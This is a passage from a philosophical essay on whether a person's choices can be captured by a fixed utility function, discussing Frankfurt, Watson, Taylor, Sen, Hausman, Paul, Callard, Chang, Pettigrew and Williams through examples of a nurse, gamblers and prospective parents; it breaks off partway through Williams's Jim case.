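Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that people can choose freely even if their choices have causes and someone could predict them. On this view, a perfect formula would not abolish choice, contrary to what Dostoyevsky's narrator says. Whether a choice is free depends on where it comes from. A friend who knows that the nurse promised her mother she would stay can predict that she will. If her mother released her from the promise, the nurse would reconsider, which an organ stop can't do, and the friend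 would change the prediction. The prediction is accurate because the nurse acts for reasons, so its accuracy can hardly show that she has none.

The narrator replies that if he is shown the calculation, he will do something else out of spite, or go mad on purpose. He is right that nobody can correctly tell a determined contrarian whether he will stay or go, since he will do the opposite. But a forecaster who keeps the prediction secret can be right every time. The narrator also follows a simpler rule than most people do, because he always does the opposite of what he hears. Anyone who knows this can get him to stay by telling him that he will go.

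A stronger answer is that the nurse's reasons have causes too. If her genes and upbringing determined what she would care about, and what she cares about determines what she does, then her choices were never up to her. Philosophers still disagree about this argument. If it is sound, the nurse was already unfree, and writing down her utility function did not make her less free. The models also don't show that anything determines her choices in advance, since the best simulations of the survey answers are still wrong about a quarter of the time.

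The compatibilist reply also assumes that the forecast is based on the person's reasons, as the friend's is. A hospital might correctly predict that the nurse will stay, but only because women her age with ailing parents usually do. That would treat her as interchangeable with them. Peng and colleagues' twins were no more accurate when given answers to 500 questions than when given 14 demographic facts, so some models sold as portraits of individuals may likewise rely on what similar people usually do. Park and colleagues' simulations, built from interviews and surveys, did better, matching the actual person more often than simulations based on demographics did.

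How someone uses the forecast matters more than how they made it. Suppose the hospital discovers that nurses accept distant posts more often when the offer comes at the end of a long shift, and starts sending offers then. Each nurse still makes her own decision, and the formula may be no more accurate than her friend's guess. But the hospital is now getting the answer it wants without giving her reasons, rather than predicting how she will respond to them, so the comparison with an organ stop is fair.

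## Thought experiments about people who judge their own desires

A nurse might leave her job for a distant one because she was tired when the offer came at the end of a long shift. The next morning, she may wish her decision hadn't depended on tiredness. She then has an opinion about her motives as well as about the two jobs. Several philosophers think that this ability to judge one's own desires is central to being a person, and that a single ranking of options leaves it out.

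Philosophers argue from imaginary cases. If two people fit the same description but differ in some way we care about, the description leaves that difference out, just as a floor plan leaves out whether a house is brick or timber. One coherent example is enough to prove that the description is incomplete, but it doesn't show how common such people are or how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by ignoring the difference. Philosophers also simplify their cases. The addicts in the best-known one always give in to their craving, whereas the real smokers in Section 4 responded to taxes.

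### Three addicts who take the same drug

The addicts in these thought experiments come from a 1971 essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have some desire. A person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

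He needs the last term because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, and still be determined never to take the drug.

Frankfurt imagines three men with the same irresistible physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates it and tries everything he can think of to resist, but always fails. The willing addict is delighted with it, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it. The third man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

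A record of only what the willing and unwilling addicts bought and took would show no difference between them. Yet the unwilling addict can truthfully say he took the drug against his will. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes it freely, even though he couldn't have stopped, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

A wanton can plan carefully, put off a small pleasure for a bigger one and work out the most efficient way to get what he wants. So someone who always chose the option with the highest expected utility could be a wanton. Frankfurt thinks that very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires are wantons. This complicates the suggestion in Section 1 that a utility model hardly likens people to animals. If Frankfurt is right, even an accurate list of the nurse's first-order wants leaves out what distinguishes her from a very clever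 animal. But the list can leave this out without implying that she lacks it, just as the hospital's payroll does.

### What the numbers record about Ann and Ruth

Suppose Ann and Ruth both crave gambling, and each spends £20 at an online casino every payday evening. Each could instead watch a film, which both rank second, or go to bed early, which both rank last. Each would be indifferent between a certain film and a 60% chance of the casino with a 40% chance of bed. The same utility function therefore describes both women, with 1 for the casino, 0.6 for the film and 0 for bed. But Ann is glad that she enjoys gambling, while Ruth hates the craving and wishes it would stop driving her to gamble.

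The function records how the three evenings rank and how far apart their scores are. It correctly predicts that both women will gamble on payday, and that either would give up a film for a 70% chance of the casino. It does not record Ruth's wish to be moved by something else. If someone gave both women free casino credit, each would get the evening with the highest score, although Ruth would regard hers as a defeat.

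A modeller can reply that these outcomes are described too coarsely, and include the craving in the descriptions. Suppose treatment would end the craving, and both women would then spend payday watching films.

| Outcome | Ann | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Has the craving, gambles | 10 | 5 |
| Has the craving, watches a film | 6 | 3 |
| Has the craving, goes to bed | 0 | 0 |
| No craving, watches a film | 8 | 10 |

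In the first three rows Ruth's numbers are half of Ann's, so both sets still describe the same preferences. The two women differ in the fourth row, where Ruth would accept the treatment because it would take her from 5 to 10, and Ann would refuse it because it would take her from 10 to 8. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a similar example in 1974, a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people have preferences about whether statements are true, including statements such as "I prefer to abstain."

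So a utility function can represent a second-order desire, but getting the information for it is harder. If no local clinic offers the treatment, the women's past choices don't reveal the fourth row, so the modeller has to ask them. If Ruth would accept the treatment at breakfast but refuse it on payday evening, even the longer table doesn't give her a fixed objective.

The fourth row also doesn't show why Ruth wants the treatment. Joan, a third gambler, might have the same numbers as Ruth only because she needs the £20, with nothing against the craving itself. The modeller could distinguish them by adding an outcome in which the casino refunds all losses, since Joan would then keep her craving and Ruth wouldn't. There may always be a further choice that distinguishes two people with different attitudes. But as with Maurice's holidays, the modeller has to know their reasons before he can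 tell which choice to offer.

### Why a higher desire should count for more

Frankfurt's theory has a similar difficulty. Ruth wants to gamble, and she also wants not to act on that desire. The theory must explain why the second desire is more truly hers than the first. Watson objects that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them just increases the number of competing desires. Ruth could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. If she needs a third-order desire to settle that, she will need a fourth-order desire to support the third, and so on.

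Frankfurt anticipated the regress. When someone commits himself "decisively" to a desire, he argues, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work need not wonder whether he wants to want that. Watson finds this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to go up another level. If commitment is enough to settle the matter, people could commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy would be unnecessary. Watson seems right, since the nurse deciding about her father mostly asks what is worth doing and seldom asks which of her desires she should act on.

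The longer table for Ann and Ruth also puts a craving and the wish to be rid of it on the same scale. If Ruth's craving gets stronger, a modeller who thinks utility measures the strength of desire must count this in favour of gambling, but for Ruth it is a reason to want the treatment more. A modeller who only records preferences avoids this mistake by writing down whatever she would choose, but then cannot explain why a stronger desire to gamble makes her keener to stop.

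Watson instead separates what people value from what they merely want. He imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. The drowning has no positive entry, "however small, on the initial 'desirability matrix'", so she isn't weighing a small merit against larger considerations. For Watson, people act freely when their judgements about what is worth doing control what they do. Ruth's judgements don't control what she does, so she has two rankings of the same three evenings.

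| | What Ruth thinks best | What moves her on payday |
|---|---|---|
| First | Film | Casino |
| Second | Bed | Film |
| Third | Casino | Bed |

Anyone who wants "Ruth's utility function" has to decide which column to use. Her spending reveals the right-hand column, which better predicts what she will do on payday. If a program managed her money, she would want it to use the left-hand column.

A person's values can be hard to identify. Watson defines them as the aims and principles that the person would, in a cool and honest moment, say make for a good life. He admits that the idea that most people have a coherent set of these is something of a fiction. Upbringing can also produce attitudes that look like values. Someone may recoil from divorce but, on reflection, see no reason to stay married. Watson concedes a further problem, which affects his account as much as Frankfurt's. In Aldous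 Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens to love the lives it has planned for them. We would hesitate to call these citizens free even if their values and motives matched perfectly.

### Weighing a want and judging it

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks the important difference lies in the kind of judgement people make about their desires. His best-known statement of this view is "What Is Human Agency?" (1985), which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* describes as a revised version of a 1976 essay.

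Taylor imagines a hungry man at the beach who can eat now, or swim first and eat afterwards. He puts off lunch only because eating now would get in the way of the swim, and if he could do both at once he would. Taylor calls someone who always decides like this a "simple weigher". He then imagines that the man is in danger and badly wants to run away, but stays because running would be cowardly. No change of circumstances would let him run like a coward and also be brave, since being brave partly consists in not running. Taylor calls deciding on such grounds "strong evaluation". For the simple weigher, wanting something is enough to make it good, whereas a strong evaluator can want something and judge the desire to be base, petty or unworthy of him.

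A strong evaluator may still run away, because he gives in to fear or decides that his children need him alive. So Taylor isn't claiming that courage has infinite utility, which would violate the continuity axiom from Section 2.

Taylor's other main example is a man who eats too much cake. The man sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation, until a friend persuades him that the only things at stake are his cholesterol, his weight and whether he can climb the stairs. He still wants to stop eating cake, but Taylor argues that his motive has changed, and his old shame may disappear.

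This is awkward for the rule that rewording a problem should never change anyone's preferences. The rule makes sense for the nurse's £6,000, which buys the same things whether her manager calls it a gain or a loss. But the man with the cake partly wants to be a certain sort of person, and the words he uses help determine what that want is, so a modeller has no neutral description of it to start from.

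Taylor thinks some descriptions are better than others. The friend might be right that the man's shame is a leftover childhood fear of losing his parents' love, or the friend might be unable to take dignity seriously. Either way, one of them has misunderstood something. Bernheim and colleagues doubted that evidence could ever prove that a person has the wrong objective, but the man with the cake is considering whether his own objective is wrong.

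Taylor makes the same point about a dilemma very like the nurse's. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young Frenchman torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance, and concluded that the man could only choose, without reasons to settle it. Taylor replies that the young man has a dilemma only because both claims bind him whether he likes it or not. If his own choice had created them, he could escape the dilemma by cancelling one. Similarly, when the nurse puts a number on staying with her father, she is probably trying to get something right rather than reporting a taste.

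To reflect these judgements in the utility function, a modeller could give "safe, after running away" a very low score. Two soldiers might share that score, one because he finds shame unpleasant and the other because he thinks running away is wrong. To tell them apart, the modeller could ask whether they would run if they were certain to feel no shame afterwards, and add another row. Taylor's objection therefore fails if it means that no utility function could fit a strong evaluator's choices. It succeeds against the idea that the score captures the whole judgement. The second soldier can defend his opinion of cowardice, and somebody else can show him that it is mistaken, neither of which is possible with a score that only records what he would choose.

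Taylor goes too far when he makes strong evaluation a condition of being a human agent. He holds that people without any such framework would be in what he calls "an identity crisis", a label that *Human agents as strong evaluators* calls possibly misleading. Imaginary cases can't establish his claim, because it is about everybody. Some people may live decently out of habit and affection, and rarely think of their desires as noble or base. Taylor would call them shallow, and they might be, but they can still act for reasons and change their minds.

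### Sen's rational fool

Amartya Sen, an economist, criticised the use of a single preference ranking to describe a person. According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his argument rests on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, illustrates the last two with the example of torture. If you try to stop someone being tortured because hearing about it makes you feel sick, your motive is sympathy. If you feel no worse off but think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your motive is commitment.

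Sen's stated target was the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, whose first principle of economics was that everyone acts only from self-interest. Sen easily refutes Edgeworth, but that part of his argument doesn't apply to the nurse's table, which allows for unselfish wants. *Amartya Sen's commitments* lists collective action, religious sacrifice and telling the truth among things a narrow self-interest theory can't explain, but an unselfish utility function can fit all of them.

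His complaint about the number of jobs that economists give to one ranking is more durable. They use it to represent a person's interests, welfare, opinion of what ought to be done, and actual choices. Suppose the nurse would be happier in the new city but stays because she thinks she owes it to her father:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| What would make her happier | Take the post | Stay |
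| What she thinks she ought to do | Stay | Take the post |
| What she chooses | Stay | Take the post |

An economist who sees only her choice and takes it as a measure of her welfare will conclude that staying makes her happier. But commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Sympathy need not do this, because if her father's loneliness would make her miserable in the new city, staying may be better for her as well.

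The economist John Harsanyi had already described people as having two rankings, one ethical and one personal. Sen objected that this leaves open which ranking a person follows when the two conflict, and proposed that people also rank the rankings. Suppose a woman likes lamb best, then chicken, then lentils, but wishes she had a taste for vegetarian food. The three dishes can be ranked in six orders, and she can rank those orders by how much she would like each to be her own taste. She might most like to have the order lentils, chicken, lamb. She might also think that chicken, lentils, lamb would be an improvement on her present tastes, even though it still puts meat first. A single "most moral" ranking of the dishes couldn't express that second opinion.

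However, a ranking of rankings doesn't determine what she will order for dinner. She may think the lentil-lover's tastes are the best to have and still ask for the lamb. Sen found much the same gap in Harsanyi's theory. He accepts that the importance of commitment varies from one area of life to another, and that economists need introspection and discussion, as well as observed choices, to measure it.

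### One ranking that includes everything

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that preferences are complicated and often incomplete, but thinks economists should keep one concept of preference and study what goes into it. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends his version of that concept, in which a preference ranks options by everything that matters to the person, including moral commitments. Economists need preferences to determine choices, which they would not do if they left out a commitment that affected what the person did.

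Someone can therefore prefer something without expecting to benefit from it. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win the Senate while correctly believing that a Democratic Senate would be better for her. The nurse likewise prefers to stay once duty is taken into account. This is a good answer to the claim that acting from commitment is incompatible with maximising utility.

But once the program's scores include what the nurse thinks she owes her father, a higher score no longer means she is better off. The health service can't claim both that its scores include everything she cares about and that maximising them improves her life.

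Hausman also concedes that his concept is "a very poor choice if one wants to understand the processes of deliberation". People with complete and consistent rankings would already have settled every conflict between their concerns, without the economist observing how. The nurse does all her thinking about her father before the modeller writes down the first number. A total ranking may not even require such thinking, since Hausman allows that parts of it may rest on whim, so Frankfurt's wanton could have one too.

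Ruth is a harder case for Hausman. She knowingly gambles on payday, so if preferences determine choices, she prefers gambling, all things considered. It seems odd to call this her total evaluation when she thinks the casino is the worst of her three evenings. Hausman could treat the craving as a constraint, like a locked door, and say that she really prefers the film. This fits Frankfurt's addicts, who can't resist, but it is less plausible for someone who could have resisted and didn't. Ruth's bank statements won't show whether she could have resisted.

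### Acting on somebody else's goals

Sen sometimes makes the stronger claim that committed people can act on goals that are not their own. The philosopher Philip Pettit challenged this in the 2005 symposium. He accepts that people can change their goals out of concern for others, but he can't see how someone could intentionally pursue a goal without making it her own. He thinks the idea conflicts with ordinary explanations of behaviour as much as with economics. If the nurse works to achieve what her father wants, achieving it has become one of her own goals.

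In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes a passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat on a plane. The man beside her asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game better. She thinks the game is a silly waste of time, but lowers the blind anyway. Sen argues that she is letting her neighbour pursue his goal without adopting it as her own.

Pettit could answer that being considerate is a goal of her own. In that thin sense, every deliberate act serves some goal of the person who does it, and a utility function can include this one by giving a low score to refusing a reasonable request. Sen is still right that his playing the game isn't something she wants. If the computer's battery died, she wouldn't be disappointed, and she might not offer to lend her charger. A modeller who listed "he plays his game" among her wants would expect her to offer it, and a program acting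 for her on the same assumption might buy him more games.

### Correcting a desire and replacing it

Suppose Ruth talks to a friend about her gambling. The friend points out that Ruth has never spent more than £20 a month on it, that she can easily afford it, and that she learned her horror of gambling from a father who lost the family's house. Ruth decides she has been too hard on herself. She withdraws her request for treatment and enjoys her evenings at the casino.

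The modeller can handle this by giving Ruth the same numbers as Ann, which leaves him with two tables for Ruth with different dates. He could have the same two tables if the casino's advertising had worn down her resistance instead. Ruth would say that her friend had corrected a mistake, and on a clear-headed day she might say that the advertising had led her into one. Listing more outcomes won't capture this difference, because it concerns how her ranking changed and whether she had good reasons to change it.

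A forecaster can often ignore why Ruth's desires changed, since he needs only the latest table. Asking may still improve his forecast, because Ruth is more likely to change back if she learns that her friend had the figures wrong. A program that acts for Ruth has to take the reason into account. If it always follows the latest table, it treats advertising and good advice as equally good ways of settling what she wants. If it keeps to the old table because that is the objective it was given, it will go on booking treatment for her after she has decided, for reasons she can explain, that she doesn't need any.

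## Thought experiments about choices that change what a person wants

Ruth changed her mind about gambling before her next decision, so that decision could follow her new wants. Some choices themselves change what a person wants, so the new wants come only afterwards. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child and did become boring, but he was happy, so his choice was a mistake only by his old standards.

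A fixed objective has to exist before the choice it guides. This man had clear wants both before and after he became a father, but becoming a father replaced the first set with the second. That change depended on which option he took, unlike the changes in values described in Section 4, which mostly happen over decades whatever people choose.

What a person will want after a choice isn't enough to decide it, even though he is the one who has to live with the result. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. Once she had the first child, she would love it more than any other she might have had, so she would be glad she hadn't waited. That is hardly a good reason not to wait, and if she did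 wait she would be glad of that too, because she would love the second child instead.

### The prospective parent and the vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks prospective parents have a more basic problem. Many people decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nobody can choose rationally this way. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but until she leaves the room she doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how strong the feeling will be. Paul thinks someone who has never had a child is in Mary's position, and that looking after a niece is too different from having one to help.

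To choose rationally, a person must give each outcome at least a rough value. If an outcome's value depends on what it is like, and she can't know that, any value she gives it is baseless. Choosing to stay childless is no more rational than choosing to have a child, since either way she is comparing childlessness with an outcome she can't value. Rules for choosing when the odds are unknown, such as taking the option with the least bad worst case, also require values for the outcomes.

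Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian spread, is usually only epistemically transformative. Having a child is often both. So is becoming a vampire, the example that opens Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In it, your friends have all become vampires. They are delighted and would never go back, but they say that no human could understand why. You don't know what their life is like, and you can't tell whether they love it because it is good or because the change gave them a vampire's tastes.

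In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that the decision to have a child can be rational. She argues only that it can't be an informed choice if it is based on imagining how having a child would feel. Someone who has a child mainly because she thinks it is her duty is not choosing on that basis.

### What other people's experience can supply

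Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes their example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't put into words, so it seems rational to look.

Other critics deny that parenthood is so mysterious. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice, and many childless people already know what it is like to be short of money and sleep. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman adds that bringing up a much younger sibling teaches a person something about being a parent. Paul answers that if Harman learned enough that way, parenthood would not be transformative for her. This reply protects the theory, but it also means that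 nobody can assume the argument applies to every prospective parent.

Pettigrew shows how to put other people's reports into the model. The chooser treats her own future utility as one more thing she is unsure of, and gives each possible value a probability. In his invented figures, parents fall into three groups:

| Utility of being a parent | Share of parents | Utility × share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
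| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| −12 | 30% | −3.6 |

The expected utility of having a child is −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0 to her, she should stay childless, even though 70% of parents put a positive value on having a child.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way is not really making her own choice, and faces a future determined by "Big Data". Pettigrew replies that she is using the figures as evidence about her own utilities, which is different from letting other people tell her what to value. He seems right, since people don't think a patient is inauthentic for asking how an operation turned out for others.

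The philosopher Sarah Moss raises the harder problem that the average may not apply to the person choosing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't know that her own chance is a half. Other traits she has never thought to ask about may matter just as much. Pettigrew answers that her estimate can be justified without being knowledge, and people do have to base most decisions on estimates like that.

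However, testimony cannot settle a disagreement between the standards a person holds before a choice and those he holds after it. If the man who was afraid of becoming boring had interviewed a thousand happy fathers, they would have confirmed that fatherhood would make him happy, and also that it would make him the sort of person he didn't want to be.

Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. That is a good reason to try Vegemite but a poor reason to have a child, because it doesn't take the child into account. It also doesn't help someone choose when both options would transform them.

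### Leaps and small steps

Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* describes decisions that replace the standards a person would use to judge them. A person opts, in her sense, by knowingly making an irreversible decision that will transform their core beliefs and desires. Afterwards, they keep judging the life they chose against the one they rejected. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Converts may change just as much, but they aren't opting, because they feel they have no alternative. People who drift into a new life through a series of small decisions aren't opting either, because they don't notice how much the decisions add up to.

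Opters replace the beliefs and desires that determine which choice is rational for them, and they can't foresee what the new ones will be like. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the idea of an optimal choice doesn't apply to such cases, though she doesn't think this makes opters mad. She suggests that, where possible, they can reasonably break the leap into reversible steps, such as living with someone before marrying, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent chair there.

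The nurse could follow this advice by asking for a three-month placement in the other city, although some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried first. But her wants might change a little each month, and each decision to stay might be right by the wants she had at the time. After two years she could be settled in a life she would have refused at the start, which is very close to what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. Small steps give her more chances to stop, but she still has to decide which of her standards to use each time.

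### Working towards a value

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both concentrate on a moment of decision, after which the change more or less happens to the person. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that people often do the work of changing themselves. One of her examples is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music without yet caring much about it. Callard calls this person's reasons "proleptic", meaning provisional versions of reasons the person expects to grasp properly later.

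Suppose a woman joins a music course and falls asleep in the slow movements. When asked why she keeps going, she can say only that she seems to be missing something in the music. A modeller could ask her to score the outcome "enjoys classical music", but she can't yet judge it, so her score would be a guess that she expects to correct. She might well refuse a pill that made every symphony delightful, because she wants to learn to hear what is good in the music. The modeller could add "through learning" to the outcome, but would then have to specify what counts as learning, which she is still finding out herself.

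The music lover in Stigler and Becker's example (Section 4) always wanted musical enjoyment and only got better at producing it. That account may fit someone who wants pleasant evenings, but it doesn't fit someone who thinks her present idea of musical enjoyment is too crude to aim at.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, considers a dilemma about people who try to acquire new values. If their new values follow from their old ones, they haven't really changed, but if the new values don't follow, it is hard to see how the change can be their own doing. Callard answers that the aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become, who will understand the value better. This explains how it can be reasonable to pursue something one only dimly understands. But a cult recruit also expects to understand the cult's teachings better later, and there may be nothing in them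 to understand.

Callard thinks parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, since many people spend years thinking about and preparing for it. If so, a prospective parent may be able to start acquiring a parent's values before the child arrives, and to reconsider if she doesn't like how they are changing her.

### Settling a choice by committing to it

The young man in Section 2 couldn't rank the army against the church, and a $500 raise didn't change that. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. He hasn't overlooked anything, so more research won't give him the answer.

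On Chang's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person whose other reasons don't settle what to do can strengthen one of them by an act of will. If the young man commits himself to the church, the reasons for joining it come to count for more in his case. He changes in the act of choosing, whereas Paul's parent changes because of what happens afterwards. Nobody could have found the objective that favoured the church among his earlier wants, because it didn't exist until he committed himself.

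Committing himself seems different from tossing a coin. If he had to make the same choice again a week later, he could toss a coin without letting himself down if he had tossed one the first time, but not if he had committed himself. A sceptic will say that his new "reason" is no better than a coin toss, because he could equally well have committed himself to the army, and can explain the difference by the plans he has made and the people he has told. Even then, Chang would be right that he had no ranking before he decided and has one now.

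Chang has also applied this idea to AI design. She argues that designers wrongly assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and that when a machine's options are on a par, a person should commit to one. The health service's program would then have to return some decisions to the nurses instead of acting on a tiny difference in the options' scores. In practice, parity would be hard to distinguish from gaps in the program's information, since a nurse might give inconsistent answers in both cases.

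### Averaging a person's selves

Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. His proposal is to think of a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. The present self uses its own beliefs, which should already take account of what the other selves know or are likely to learn. But it averages everybody's utilities:

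utility of an outcome = (*w*₁ × past utility) + (*w*₂ × present utility) + (*w*₃ × future utility)

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ add up to 1.

Suppose the nurse is 35 and deciding whether to have a child. At 20 she longed for one, but now she would rather not. She expects that if she had a child, she would come to value being a parent very highly, and that if she didn't, her values would stay as they are. To keep the example simple, she is sure of all these numbers:

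| | At 20 | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| Stays childless | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The answer depends on the weights:

| Weights (at 20, now, later) | Has a child | Stays childless | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 30 | 60 | Stay childless |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 55 | 60 | Stay childless |
| 0%, 30%, 70% | 65 | 60 | Have a child |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 58.5 | 56 | Have a child |

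Her beliefs and wants are the same in every row. If she ignores her past self, she should have a child only if her later self gets more than 60% of the weight. If she weighs her present and later selves equally, giving 7% of the weight to the wishes she had at 20 is enough to reverse the result.

The utilities must also be on one scale, which brings back the problem of the two nurses who wanted the same post. Halving all the utilities she would have as a parent would lower the third row's score for having a child from 65 to 37. One way to match the scales is to use as the unit a difference that matters equally to both selves, such as the difference between a sprained ankle and a broken leg. But a broken leg may well matter more to someone who has to carry a baby. Paul has objected to these comparisons and to treating a person's future selves as if they were other people.

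### What could justify the weights

Pettigrew argues that rationality doesn't require giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves, although equal weights look fair. Suppose a man lives in an oppressive society that his past and present selves both rate at 10. By campaigning, he could improve it to a level that all his selves would rate at 20. Or he could learn to love it as it is, so that his future self would rate it at 50. With equal weights, campaigning scores 20 and learning to love oppression scores (10 + 10 + 50) / 3, or about 23, a result Pettigrew finds intolerable.

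Pettigrew prefers to give more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, following the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Two selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by similar values, or by a sacrifice one made that benefits the other. Pettigrew's example is Fernando, who can promise a tenth of his pension to charity now but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have it. The more strongly his retired self objects, the further its values are from his present ones and the less weight it gets, so a stronger objection isn't enough to override his present wish.

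By this rule, the nurse might give 40% of the weight to her later self as a parent and 60% to her present self. Having a child would then score 50, and she would stay childless. But the rule lets people discount any future self whose values differ from their present ones. At the start of *A Christmas Carol*, the miser Scrooge would have given hardly any weight to the generous man he was about to become. A generous man about to become a miser would discount his future self just as heavily, and most of us would think he was right. The values differ by the same amount in both cases. To treat the cases differently, someone has to judge that generosity is better than meanness, or at least that one change came about for better reasons than the other.

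Pettigrew accepts that rationality puts few limits on the weights, and says that the limits he does find are closer to moral ones. The nurse can therefore use the formula to organise her decision, but she still has to choose the weights herself.

It would be worse if somebody else chose the weights. Pettigrew discusses this problem for "nudges", which are supposed to steer people towards choices they would themselves judge better. If a nudge changes someone's values, that person's later approval is weak evidence that the nudge was legitimate. The health service could send the nurse to the new city against her will, wait for her to settle in, and then cite her contentment as proof that it had been right. Someone could use the same argument to defend AI systems that influence what their users want.

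### How abstract a fixed objective would have to be

A defender of fixed objectives can say, like Stigler and Becker, that a more general desire stays the same in all these cases. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. The joke works because he would want pleasant food both before and after the change, and broccoli would be pleasant once he liked it.

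It is harder to say what objective stays the same when the nurse becomes a parent. Pettigrew raises two objections to the obvious candidate, which is getting what she wants at the time she wants it. First, a writer may long to have finished a novel but stop caring about it once it is done. She will never have what she wants while she still wants it, yet it is surely reasonable for her to write the book. Second, this objective favours any change that makes a person's values easier to satisfy, however much the person now objects to that change. Adding a ranking of possible values doesn't help if becoming a parent would change that ranking too.

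Pettigrew's weighted average avoids both objections, but it is a fixed objective only if each self keeps the same weight whenever the person makes a decision. He thinks equal weights are the only principled way to ensure this, but he doesn't require them. If the present self gets extra weight, the weights shift as the person gets older, and their decisions may shift too. He accepts that these shifts can lead someone to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but denies that this makes them irrational.

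These thought experiments therefore rule out a fixed objective that lists the value of children, careers and cities in advance and binds a person for life, but not one as abstract as "the best balance of what I value at different times". Someone could keep that abstract objective for life, but the nurse can't use it to decide until someone fills in what she would value as a parent and how much that should count now. Other parents can help her with the first question, but the second is partly a decision about who to become. If Callard and Chang are even partly right, a program could not discover her answer to it in advance, because she would still be working it out or would settle it only by committing herself.

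## Arguments over treating people as sums of satisfied preferences

Pettigrew averages the utilities of one person's past, present and future selves. Utilitarians similarly combine the well-being of different people, holding that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Many modern utilitarians measure well-being by how far a person's preferences are satisfied. The health service's program would be utilitarian in this sense if it added up every nurse's score and chose the assignment of posts with the highest total.

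### George's preferences and everybody's

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more eagerly.

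Williams gives no numbers, but suppose a modeller could put everyone's utilities on one scale:

| | George accepts | George refuses |
|---|---|---|
| George | 20 | 60 |
| His wife | 70 | 30 |
| Their children | 60 | 30 |
| People the weapons might harm | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 160 |

George's row already includes his opposition to the weapons. If he maximises his own utility, he refuses the job and keeps his principles. He has to accept it only if somebody adds his row to the others and expects him to act on the total.

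Critics of utility often object at once to measuring a person's good by satisfied preferences and to adding the results across people. The objections that one person's gain can't make up for another's loss and that people become mere containers of satisfaction both depend on the adding. The objection that deprived people learn to want very little doesn't, since it would apply even to a castaway with nobody else to add. Williams's objection about George depends on George having to act on a total that gives his own projects no special place. It would still apply if the total were calculated by a more complicated method than addition.

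### George, Jim and integrity

In Williams's other case, a traveller called Jim arrives by accident in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. Because Jim is a guest, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one villager himself. Otherwise, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers are begging Jim to accept.

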